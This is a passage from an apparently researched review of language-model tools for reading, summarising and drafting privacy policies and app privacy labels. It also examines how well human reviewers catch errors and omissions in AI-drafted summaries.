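Freiberger and colleagues divided PRISMe's users into four groups by how they used it. Three people stopped after a few interactions and were often satisfied with the smiley and a short summary. Four had little prior knowledge and relied heavily on the suggested questions. The researchers consider these seven people the most vulnerable to hallucinations, which would mean that errors are most likely to mislead the people who most need the tool. They consider another seven, who tended to know more about privacy and asked for evidence, the least vulnerable.

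The study did not include deliberate errors to see how many people would notice them. Some participants were sceptical. One doubted whether certain statements came from the policy, and six wanted links to the relevant passages. But the crowdworkers who rated PriBot's answers were much more lenient than its developers. Professional reviewers can also trust a tool too much, but an employer can require them to read the policy.

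Links make it easier to spot a hallucination or a misquoted clause, but they are less helpful with omissions. In the example about free accounts, a link would lead to a real sentence promising not to share location with advertisers, which would probably make the reader more confident in the wrong answer.

In their earlier paper, Freiberger and colleagues recommend highlighting evidence in important answers and showing how reliable those answers are, without users having to ask. A tool could also list the sections it has not searched, which would at least tell readers that the answer might be incomplete.

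### The argument for longer policies

The tools described so far try to make existing policies easier to understand. In *Make Privacy Policies Longer and Appoint LLM Readers*, Pałka and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should write policies differently now that language models can read them. A policy that precisely describes everything a company does with personal data would be too long for most people to read, and a shorter one has to leave out details. Pałka and colleagues argue that this trade-off disappears if people can ask a model for the parts that matter to them. They want the law to require clear, comprehensive policies, even if nobody reads them in full.

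To test the idea, they wrote a mock policy in this format and had GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer questions that consumers might ask. They consider the results good enough to support changing the law. According to Mori and colleagues, the team's work showed that GPT-4 could take in the information in such a policy with high precision.

Other studies partly support the proposal. All three models in Mori and colleagues' test failed when the policy did not connect data with purposes, and a comprehensive policy would state those connections. In PRISMe's rerun, 87 of the 143 refusals happened because the policy was vague or lacked the information. No policy would cover some of those questions, but a more detailed one could have answered others. Comprehensive policies would also give regulators more specific promises to compare with what companies do.

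The experiment is less informative about policies that companies would write, because Pałka and colleagues wanted their policy to be clear, whereas a company may want to keep its options open. Help Net Security's news report *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode* describes AI providers' policies that have grown longer but still rely on words such as "may" and "might". A law would therefore have to require precision, since length alone would give readers more text without more information. Regulators would also need a way to check whether a policy was complete.

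Longer policies also have more places for exceptions. Two of the three models missed a use of email addresses in a policy that fits on about one page. A comprehensive policy might run to hundreds of pages, which would make RAG more tempting and increase the risk that its search misses something. Pałka and colleagues could reply that a clear policy would put each exception next to the rule it changes. That would prevent the error in the example about free accounts, but only if companies followed the format.

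If companies published only the full policy, people who lack a suitable model or do not trust one would be worse off. The GDPR requires companies to provide this information concisely and in plain language. A company could publish a short notice alongside the full policy, but someone would then have to decide what to leave out.

A chat also depends on people knowing what to ask. Someone who does not suspect that a fitness app sells health data may ask only about location, and will not learn about the sale even if the answer is accurate.

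## Software drafts and human refinement: semi-automated authoring

In semi-automated authoring, software drafts a short notice, label or summary of a privacy policy, and a person corrects and approves it. The idea predates current language models. Harkous and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they did not mean Polisis to remove people from the process where legal liability might arise.

*Overcoming the hurdle of legal expertise* (2025) presents a structured model for the content of smartwatch privacy policies. It rejects language models for legally binding text because their output can be wrong and can vary between runs, but accepts them for converting a policy into the structured model if legal experts then check the result.

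In a 2026 review of 290 papers, Pan and colleagues call for more research on human checking because hallucinations can otherwise go unnoticed. In another 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues ask designers of visual summaries to work with legal experts. There is little research on producing privacy policies, however. Only 32 of the 290 papers deal with it, and about half of those are about summarising existing policies.

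### The argument

The case for semi-automated authoring has four premises:

1. Software makes mistakes when it extracts data practices.
2. Some of these mistakes mislead readers or create legal liability.
3. A person who has the source text can correct them.
4. Correcting a draft costs less than writing from nothing.

Plenty of evidence shows that even recent models such as GPT-5.1 make extraction errors. Better models will make fewer mistakes, which weakens the case for paying a person to check everything. But a better model cannot determine what a company meant by "partners" if the policy never explains it.

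Errors can harm both readers and companies. A reader may act on a wrong answer, such as the one GPT-4o gave about opting out of IEEE's data collection. In the US, a company that publishes a false notice can face a deception case. *Privacy Bills of Materials (PriBOM)* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites lawsuits against Google and Facebook as examples of the legal risk. Other errors are harmless, such as calling a phone's model number "device information", so a reviewer with limited time should start with recipients, negations and conditions.

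A person can correct a wrong recipient or restore a missing condition by comparing the draft with the policy, but that does not mean people do so reliably in ordinary working conditions.

The claim that software drafts reduce cost has the weakest support. Software can save writing time, but a reviewer checking for omissions still has to read the policy, which takes about an hour for TikTok's. A fair comparison also has to hold quality constant, because a careless notice takes less time to write.

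### Who the author is

Unlike a company describing its own practices, a third party such as a researcher or browser extension developer has only the published text.

| | The company | A third party |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Its staff, code, contracts and policy | The policy |
| The policy mentions unnamed "partners" | Can look up who they are | Can only report that the policy does not name them |
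| The policy is false or out of date | Can correct the policy | Will probably repeat the error |
| Responsibility | Must give people an accurate notice | Must describe the policy accurately |

The GDPR makes the controller responsible for informing people about the use of their data. Articles 13 and 14 list what the controller must tell them, and Article 12 requires clear and concise language. The controller keeps this duty when software writes the draft. If a generated notice omits an advertising company that receives users' locations, the controller is responsible for the omission.

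A third party's summary does not fulfill that duty. Its author should also attribute its claims to the policy, as in "According to the policy, the company deletes your data after a year," because the author cannot know whether the company does so.

Tao and colleagues point out that developers often lack legal training, while the lawyers who write privacy notices do not know the app's technical details. A lawyer who corrects a draft without a developer's help may therefore know little more about the code than someone outside the company.

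A company also has a motive to make its practices sound harmless. It can replace an accurate sentence in the draft with a vague one, and its reviewer may approve the change. A third party has less reason to do this but cannot fill in the missing facts.

### One clause through the workflow

Suppose a fitness app's policy contains this invented clause:

> If you connect a heart-rate monitor, we share your readings with research partners, unless you opt out in Settings.

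A third party who wants to publish a summary could handle it as follows:

| Step | What happens | Result for this clause |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Software extracts the practice and writes a sentence | "The company shares your heart rate with research partners." |
| Link | Software stores the clause, its location and the date of the policy with the sentence | The editor sees the clause and the sentence side by side |
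| Flag | Software marks possible problems | The draft has lost the words after "if" and "unless", and the clause does not define "research partners" |
| Edit | A person corrects the sentence | "If you connect a heart-rate monitor, the company shares your readings with research partners unless you opt out." |
| Approve | The person reads the rest of the policy, adds what is missing and signs off on this version | A later section counts insurers as research partners, so the person adds "including insurers" |
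| Repeat | Software compares each new version of the policy with the old one | The company removes the opt-out, so the sentence goes back to the editor |

The most important correction comes from the approval step. An editor could not have identified the insurers from the draft or the linked clause, and one who checked only the flagged problems would have approved a sentence that did not reveal them.

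Linking text to its source is the easiest step to build. *Privy* (2026) describes a browser assistant that helps people exercise rights such as deletion and lets them request exact excerpts from the policy, with links to the source. A company also needs links from its notice to its code, so it can find out why a sentence is there. Pan and colleagues found that many generators use improvised formats that make these links hard to maintain.

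Links to code are also less clear-cut than links to text. In *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (Su, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers saw a total of 2,426 short pieces of code, each with a label such as "advertising", and chose the three statements in each piece that were most relevant to its label. Their choices were highly subjective. Language models trained on these choices agreed with the programmers about as well as the programmers agreed with each other. A link can therefore take a reviewer to a plausible line of code, but another expert might have chosen a different one.

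Simple rules can flag some errors in a draft, such as a dropped "unless". A model's own confidence is harder to use. PriBot's confidence score, for example, barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

At the approval stage, the editor could write down the data, recipient and conditions before looking at the draft. Tang and colleagues used a similar procedure to test their system. Writing the answer first makes it harder to accept the software's answer without thinking, but it takes up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

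The last step can fail if the software tracks only the linked clause. If the company adds insurers to its definition of research partners a year later, the clause about heart rate stays the same and the software reports no change, even though the company may now share the readings with insurers. The summary therefore needs links to the definitions it depends on, or the editor has to read every change to the policy.

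### An annotation tool that learns from corrections

*A 'Human-in-the-Loop' approach for Information Extraction* (Gebauer, Maschhur and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that suggests passages from privacy policies and lets experts decide whether to use them. The tool is meant to turn policies into TILT, a machine-readable format for the information that the GDPR requires. Other programs can then use the TILT version for icons, dashboards or chatbots.

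An annotator opens a policy and sees a list of items to find, such as the right to withdraw consent. For each item, the software lists the paragraphs most likely to contain it. The annotator can go to a suggested paragraph, search the full text, or mark a different passage. The software saves these decisions and uses them to retrain the model, which should improve its suggestions as people work.

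Gebauer and colleagues tested the suggestions on five rights in 60 German policies. The policies had 16,635 paragraphs, and each right appeared in fewer than 100 of them. The best of three models was Sentence-BERT, which turns whole sentences into vectors.

The researchers counted a search as successful if a correct paragraph was among the model's top five suggestions. By this measure, Sentence-BERT's F1 was between 0.86 and 0.93. When the model had to decide which paragraphs contained the right to withdraw consent, rather than offer a shortlist, its F1 was only 0.58. This is a good argument for having a person make the final decision. The model was too inaccurate to do so, but it could often reduce 277 paragraphs to five that included a correct one.

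The test also measured whether the models' probabilities were realistic, which matters for flagging uncertainty. It used the Brier score, the average of (*c* − *p*)², where *p* is the model's probability that a paragraph contains the right, and *c* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01 if the paragraph contains the right and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Sentence-BERT scored between 0.01 and 0.05, while a standard BERT classifier scored about 0.25, the same as a model that gives every paragraph a probability of 0.5.

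The researchers assumed that every policy mentions each right. If a policy does not mention the right to complain, the tool still suggests five paragraphs, and a hurried annotator might mark the closest one. That would hide the omission, which is often what a regulator wants to know about.

Gebauer and colleagues conclude that the approach can significantly speed up extraction, but they did not time any annotators or compare their work with and without suggestions. They also did not test whether retraining improved the model. They warn that annotators' mistakes could bias later versions, which could then suggest the same mistakes to other annotators. They recommend testing each new version on a fixed dataset before it replaces the old one.

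### Privacy labels from policy text

In *Toward the Cure of Privacy Policy Reading Phobia*, Pan, Hoang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to fill in the privacy labels that Google requires in its app store. At the time, GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at once, and it tended to answer "yes" when a question came with a long text. The researchers therefore used a classifier to sort each policy's passages by topic, then gave GPT-3 only the passages relevant to each label entry.

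Two PhD students read the policies of 52 apps and wrote correct labels for comparison, with a senior researcher settling their remaining disagreements.

| Part of the label | F1 |
|---|---|
| Data the company collects | 0.75 |
| Data it shares with third parties | 0.63 |
| Security practices (encryption and deletion requests) | 0.93 |

The part of these drafts about third parties would need the most correction. The researchers also tried replacing the classifier with a second language model on about a fifth of the apps. This gave an F1 of 0.72 for third-party sharing but cost roughly five times as much. GPT-3 is now very old, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve.

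Some errors came from catch-all entries such as "other info", and others from clauses that apply only to certain people. For example, a company may collect data from adults but not from children, and Google's label has no separate columns for the two groups. Marking the data as either collected or not collected would be partly wrong, so the person approving the label has to decide how to present the practice.

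Other errors arose before GPT-3 received any text. The privacy policy of the game Super Slime Simulator told users how to request deletion of their data. The classifier filed that passage under third-party sharing, so GPT-3 did not receive it when filling in the deletion entry, and the label wrongly indicated that users could not request deletion. When the researchers gave GPT-3 the passage by hand, it filled in the entry correctly. A reviewer who saw only GPT-3's original input would have missed the error.

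The method can also help people check labels that developers have already written. About 12.6% of the data types listed as collected in apps' policies were missing from their labels. For example, the policy for the game Match Masters listed location, but its label did not. The software found 90.1% of these gaps, but this figure is recall, so it does not measure how many correct labels the software would wrongly flag. Google exempts some practices from disclosure, and the researchers suggest the tool as an aid for legal experts who can judge whether an exemption applies.

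A label that software drafts from a policy can be no more accurate than the policy. If the developer forgot to mention an advertising library in the policy, the label will omit it too.

### Matcha: drafting from code

Developers can avoid that problem by starting from the app's code. *Matcha* (Li, Cranor and colleagues, 2024) describes an add-on for Android Studio, a program many developers use to write Android apps. The add-on searches the code for commands that access personal data or send data off the phone, and takes the developer to each one. The developer then answers questions such as what the data is, whether it leaves the phone, and why.

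Matcha also looks for 58 third-party libraries, such as those for advertising and analytics. One of the researchers had read the providers' guidance on what these libraries collect, and Matcha uses this information to fill in part of the label. The developer checks the optional entries and removes any that do not apply.

The tool depends on people because code analysis cannot follow data after it leaves the phone. The code may show that an app sends an email address to the company's server, but not whether the company deletes it the next day or sells it.

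Twelve developers made a label for one of their own apps, first with Google's online form and then with Matcha:

| | Google's form | Matcha |
|---|---|---|
| Types of data reported, all apps | 52 | 92 |
| Purposes reported, all apps | 70 | 212 |
| Average time | 9.8 minutes | 30 minutes |

Eleven of the 12 developers corrected errors in their first privacy label. Most of the errors were omissions, and 78% involved third-party libraries. One developer did not realise that an advertising library estimated users' locations from their IP addresses, and believed it could not get locations because the app never asked for location permission.

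Developers also corrected the software. They added 62 notes about code that might send data off the phone, and in 34 they indicated that the code did not send personal data or that an exemption applied. Three developers also added data that Matcha had missed. The corrections did not always help. One developer who had classified gender correctly in Google's form later entered it as sexual orientation in Matcha. In early trials, overconfident developers had rejected correct suggestions, so the researchers added more guidance.

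The study has no independent ground truth. The developers themselves judged which of their two labels was right, so an error in both would have gone unnoticed. They also used Matcha second, after they had already thought about the task once. Still, their explanations show that many corrections came from information they had forgotten or never known.

Matcha took three times as long as Google's form, which complicates the argument about cost. Its suggestions led developers to do work that they had skipped before. Developers might have needed even longer to reach the same accuracy with Google's form, but the study did not test this.

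Li and colleagues acknowledge that Matcha cannot stop a developer from hiding a practice. It can also put honest developers at a disadvantage, because an app with a complete label looks more intrusive than a competitor's app with an incomplete one. They suggest that Google verify labels and reward accurate disclosure.

### PriGen and the 74% figure

PriGen is a research project that aims to turn an app's code into short "privacy captions" for developers to use in notices. In their review, Pan and colleagues credit it with cutting the time less experienced developers need to draft privacy statements by up to 74%.

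That figure comes from an experiment in Jain, Ghanavati and colleagues' *Towards Fine-Grained Localization of Privacy Behaviors* (2023). Software highlighted the lines of code that seemed relevant to privacy, and participants wrote the captions themselves instead of editing drafts. The experiment supports showing people where to look, but it does not test whether correcting a draft is faster than writing one.

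The study was also very small. Six software professionals at the researchers' university described 20 pieces of code, 10 with highlights and 10 without. The largest time saving, 74%, was in the group with about two years of development experience. Another person in that group cut their average time per statement by 43%, from 9.7 minutes to 5.5. The more experienced group benefited less. Highlights made little difference to the quality of anyone's sentences, which Jain and colleagues attribute to all six already knowing something about privacy.

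Three of the participants then judged whether the 230 highlighted lines were relevant. One accepted 121, another 148 and the third 174. Highlights were least useful when the software marked nearly every line of a short piece of code or only one line of a long piece.

### Questionnaires and shared inventories

A simpler way to draft a notice is to ask the company questions. For *Interactive GDPR-Compliant Privacy Policy Generation for Software Applications*, Sangaroonsilp, Dam and colleagues (2024) collected 1,081 clauses from the policies of ten online-learning services, sorted them into categories derived mainly from the GDPR, and removed duplicates. Their program, PPGen, asks a developer about the app, uses each answer to choose the next question, and assembles a policy from the matching clauses.

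PPGen produced a more complete policy than three online generators and a generative AI tool, where "complete" means that the policy covers the required topics. A developer who has forgotten about an advertising library will answer the questions wrongly and get a complete policy that is false. Developers in the Matcha study often made this kind of mistake.

In large companies, one person may not be able to answer all the questions. Tao and colleagues propose PriBOM, a shared table that designers, programmers and lawyers fill in together. Each row describes one element of the app's screen, such as a button. It records the code behind the element, the permissions and data it uses, any third-party libraries involved, and the matching passages in the privacy policy and privacy label.

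In one example from a real app, the row for a "share" menu item links it to code that can request the user's approximate location. The same row contains the policy's sentence about location and the label's location entry. Software fills in the technical fields by analysing the code, and existing tools could suggest the others. People then complete and correct the table.

PriBOM handles the last step of the workflow better than a tool that only reads policies. If a programmer changes the code behind the menu item, a lawyer can find the policy sentences that may need to change. If a user complains about the menu item, the team can find the code behind it. However, an app can also collect data in the background, which a table organised by screen elements can miss.

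Tao and colleagues surveyed 150 people in technical and non-technical roles. About 83% agreed that PriBOM would improve communication about privacy, and 72% gave positive answers about understanding its content. The survey measured opinions of the design, so it is not evidence that teams using PriBOM write more accurate notices.

Pan and colleagues warn that privacy notices can become incomplete or outdated when developers use AI to change apps quickly, and they want companies to make updating notices part of their release process. The drafting software would then have new changes to flag at each release, and the people who approve the notice would have less time to read them.

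## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

The case for semi-automated authoring depends on a person correcting the software's mistakes. Suppose a policy describes 40 data practices and the software drafts a list of 36, of which 33 are correct and 3 are hallucinations.

| Review | Correct items | Wrong items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3 | 92% | 83% |
| A person checks the 36 listed items | 33 | 0 | 100% | 83% |
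| A person also reads the policy and finds everything missing | 40 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A reviewer who checks only the list can delete the three wrong items, which raises F1 from 87% to 90%. To find the seven missing practices, the reviewer has to read the policy.

The outcome is a little better if the three wrong items misrepresent real clauses. A reviewer with the clauses at hand can then correct the items instead of deleting them, which raises recall to 90% but still leaves four practices missing.

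All of this assumes that the reviewer notices every wrong item on the list, which is optimistic.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's recommendation without checking it properly. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Either could lead a reviewer to approve a plausible mistake.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much a model's suggestions influence people who label text. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some crowdworkers worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama and could accept or ignore them. The table gives the results for GPT-4 on the New York excerpts.

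| Measure | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that most annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 when the annotators' majority labels are the ground truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per annotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Annotators who saw the suggestions felt more confident but took some seconds longer, which may have been because they also had to rate the suggestions. The number of excerpts labelled as describing people who based their vaccine decisions on data went from 4 to 19, so a researcher counting motives would have reached a different conclusion.

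The labels did not necessarily get worse, since the task was subjective and some suggestions may have reminded people of a label they had overlooked. But the model's F1 rose by 0.32 without any change to the model, so when people agree with a model's answer after seeing it, their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right. Tang and colleagues hid their model's answers from reviewers for this reason.

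The excerpts were about as long as a segment of a privacy policy, and each could have several labels, as in OPP-115. But the annotators were not experts, and Schroeder and colleagues say specialists might resist the suggestions more.

Professionals can also miss errors in AI-generated text. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with them adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The doctors knew the subject and the drafts were short, so a lawyer approving a long privacy notice might do no better.

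### Legal review with quoted evidence

Reviewers did much better in an experiment where the software showed them its evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. The documents average about 55 pages per case.

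Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes, then each reviewed 12 cases to decide whether each case met seven requirements. They had up to 10 minutes per case. One group worked unaided, while the other saw recommendations from an assistant based on GPT-4.1, with quotations that software had matched to the court file.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
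|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request does not exceed the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

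On average, the assistant raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. The students caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases. Assisted students also found more of the defects for some requirements, but they found fewer incorrect addresses (63% versus 68%). The difference is only one case out of 19, so it may be due to chance.

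The experiment is a good model for checking a privacy policy against a fixed list, such as the information the GDPR requires, because both tasks involve searching a long document for scattered evidence. But students had to answer every question on the court's list, even when the assistant had found nothing, so omissions were visible. A draft list of data practices doesn't show which practices the software overlooked. The experiment therefore supports having reviewers check quotations, but it does not test whether they would find the seven missing practices.

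### Finding what a draft leaves out

Medical researchers have studied omissions more directly, because AI tools now draft many clinical notes and summaries. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians working without assistance found 50.4% of the omissions in AI-written summaries.

Software then marked source sentences that seemed important and missing from the summary. With this help, the clinicians found 60.3% themselves. Together, the clinicians and the software's flags covered 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer.

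If these rates applied to the policy with 40 practices, a reviewer who read it without help would find three or four of the seven omissions, raising recall from 83% to about 91%. At 79% coverage, recall would reach about 96% if the reviewer acted on every correct flag.

To limit missed omissions to a chosen level, the software had to flag 26% to 29% of the source sentences in radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations, and 62% to 72% in longer documents with summaries about 7 to 13 times shorter. Privacy policies with short summaries resemble these longer documents, so a reviewer might still have to read most of the policy.

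Experts also disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from summaries of hospital stays. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71 of those. Reviewers of a privacy summary could similarly disagree about whether it needs to mention, for example, that the company's hosting provider stores users' email addresses.

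It is less clear whether people find omissions harder to spot than other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, concludes that omissions may be harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro's group in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

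One possible explanation is that doctors know what a complete answer should contain. A company's privacy lawyer may likewise notice that a draft does not mention the advertising library in the company's app, whereas an outside editor can consult only the policy.

### Using another model as the reviewer

A company could have a second model look for omissions, but models are especially bad at finding them. Fox and colleagues gave models pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error and measured how often the flawed note got the lower score. This happened 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

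*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap outside medicine. Models reviewing lists of acceptable answers detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

Fox and colleagues improved the results by having a model first list the facts in the source, then check whether each one appeared in the note. The better of two versions wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes and caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, so it could supplement a human reader but not replace one.

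### Errors people make without software

A fair test of software drafts compares them with unaided human work, which also contains many errors. In the Los Angeles study, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them because of serious defects, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. Court attorneys spent about four minutes on each case on average.

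The closest equivalent for privacy notices is the label that developers fill in for Google's app store. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% of the labels misrepresented the app's data practices. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 apps and found both under-reporting and over-reporting. It attributes these errors to the design of Google's form, a lack of standard guidelines and poor tools.

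Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared the labels and privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps. The two differed on 33% of disclosures about collection and 31% of those about sharing, usually because the label omitted something in the policy. More than 90% of the apps had at least one inconsistency.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Khatun and Bello used a language model to read the policies and compared 14 types of data for both collection and sharing, or 28 disclosures per app. If the model made random errors on 5% of them, about 76% of apps with no inconsistencies would appear to have at least one. They also assumed that a company shares everything it collects if its policy says only "we may share your information". Occasional extraction errors affect the disclosure-level figures less, but the assumption about sharing could still inflate the sharing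 figure.

The Matcha experiment helps explain such errors. The developers mostly filled in Google's form from memory, and Li and colleagues found that eight of the 12 had misunderstood the label's terms. One thought that data counted as collected even if it never left the phone, contrary to Google's definition. With Matcha's help, the developers removed 34 of their original 52 data-type entries, so they had over-reported as well as left things out.

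Trained annotators also disagree, as they did on OPP-115. Worledge and colleagues gave their annotators detailed guidelines, but agreement still ranged from a kappa of 0.50 for the debt's balance to 0.77 for the debtor's address. The team added a third annotator and took the majority answer.

Most research on privacy policies does not report how often human annotators agreed with each other. Of the 290 papers that Pan and colleagues reviewed, 37 described their annotators and only 12 gave a measure of agreement. About 15 papers used researchers with PhD-level training as annotators, and four used domain experts such as privacy lawyers. Without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell whether a tool's low score comes from its own errors or from unclear policy text.

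Human reviewers can miss correct labels that a model finds. This happened in several cases in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text by traits of its speaker, where annotators saw the model's answer only after making their own decision.

### Comparing review designs

The way a company organises its review largely determines which errors a reviewer can find.

| Design | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Known cost |
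|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the output | Implausible statements, statements the reviewer knows to be false | Plausible errors, most omissions | 4.5 minutes to edit each clinical note in a simulation |
| Checking quoted evidence | Hallucinations, wrong recipients, conditions dropped from the quoted clause | Omissions, exceptions elsewhere in the policy | 26% less time than unaided review in the court study |
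| Reading the source first | Omissions and distant exceptions, as well as the errors above | Whatever the reader overlooks or misunderstands | About an hour just to read TikTok's policy |
| Two independent reviewers | One person's oversights, clauses with more than one reading | Mistakes that both make | At least twice the time, plus settling disagreements |
| Sampling | Errors common enough to appear in the sample | Errors in summaries outside the sample | About 50 hours for 100 policies at 30 minutes each |
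| Reviewing uncertain or high-stakes clauses | Errors in the selected clauses | Confident errors, clauses the software did not select | 26% to 72% of source sentences in the medical tests |

Having a reviewer approve the output can catch errors. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard drug name often looks wrong on the page, whereas a summary sentence such as "The company shares your location with advertisers" looks reasonable even if the policy says "analytics providers".

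Two reviewers help most if they make different mistakes. If each independently finds half of the seven omissions, together they will find about five. In practice they would probably find fewer, because both are likely to miss the same obscure clause. Starting from the same draft also influences both reviewers, so at least one should read the policy before seeing the draft.

Sampling suits a researcher or regulator with thousands of summaries. If a random sample of 100 contains no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%. But among 10,000 summaries, a 3% rate would mean 300 with serious errors, and the reviewer would not know which ones they were.

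Selecting clauses by the model's confidence works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which was barely true of PriBot. It is safer to select them by how much a mistake would matter. For example, a company could have a person check every statement about health data, children or sales to third parties. The software still has to find those clauses first, so the reviewer would never see a clause about selling health data if the software missed it. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviews only the items on which the annotators and the model disagree. This saves expert time but leaves any mistake shared by the annotators and the model uncorrected.

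These designs may not save time compared with writing a summary from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistants help most when checking an answer is faster than finding it. This is true of a retention period with a quotation attached, but not of confirming that a summary is complete.

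All of these experiments come from other fields or from tasks that only partly resemble reviewing a policy summary. *Grand Challenges for Research on Privacy Documents*, written by Schaub, Utz and colleagues after a research seminar in January 2025, calls for a comprehensive study comparing machine-assisted annotations of policies with human ones. It also recommends keeping annotation instructions to about a page and highlighting negations in the text, and both would suit reviewers too.

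### Whether better models make review unnecessary

Some experiments suggest that a human reviewer adds little. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), language models checked legal invoices against billing rules with up to 92% accuracy, while experienced lawyers reached no more than 72%. The lawyers took three to five minutes per invoice, and the fastest model took 3.6 seconds.

The court experiment is more relevant because it measured people and software together. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Adding a student to the assistant raised accuracy by one to three percentage points on six requirements and lowered it by two points on the other, but these differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, and a current model would probably leave fewer errors for the student to correct.

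Review can make a good draft worse. Suppose a reviewer fixes half of the wrong statements but introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. If 10% of the draft's statements are wrong, review lowers the error rate to 6.8%. If only 1% are wrong, review raises it to about 2.5%. At these rates, review does more harm than good when the draft's error rate is below about 4%. This threshold is unknown for privacy summaries. To estimate it, researchers would have to measure how often reviewers introduce mistakes as well as how often they remove them.

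However, many disputed clauses in privacy policies lack the fairly clear rules that invoices and court files have. Pan and colleagues note that the meaning of phrases such as "adequate security measures" often depends on legal and organisational context. Disagreements among trained annotators are good evidence that this problem is real, and a better model cannot solve it when a sentence has two correct readings.

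When the meaning of a clause is disputed, a model could report both readings instead of a person choosing one. An outside editor who chooses may only be guessing. A company can find out what its own clause should say, so disputed meaning is a strong reason for it to review its own notice. It is a weaker reason for a third party to review every summary.

The company also stays legally responsible for its notice, even if a model wrote it, but this is not evidence that human review would have prevented a false statement. If a lawyer approves 36 items without opening the policy, the company has a named person to hold responsible, but the lawyer will not have found the seven missing practices.
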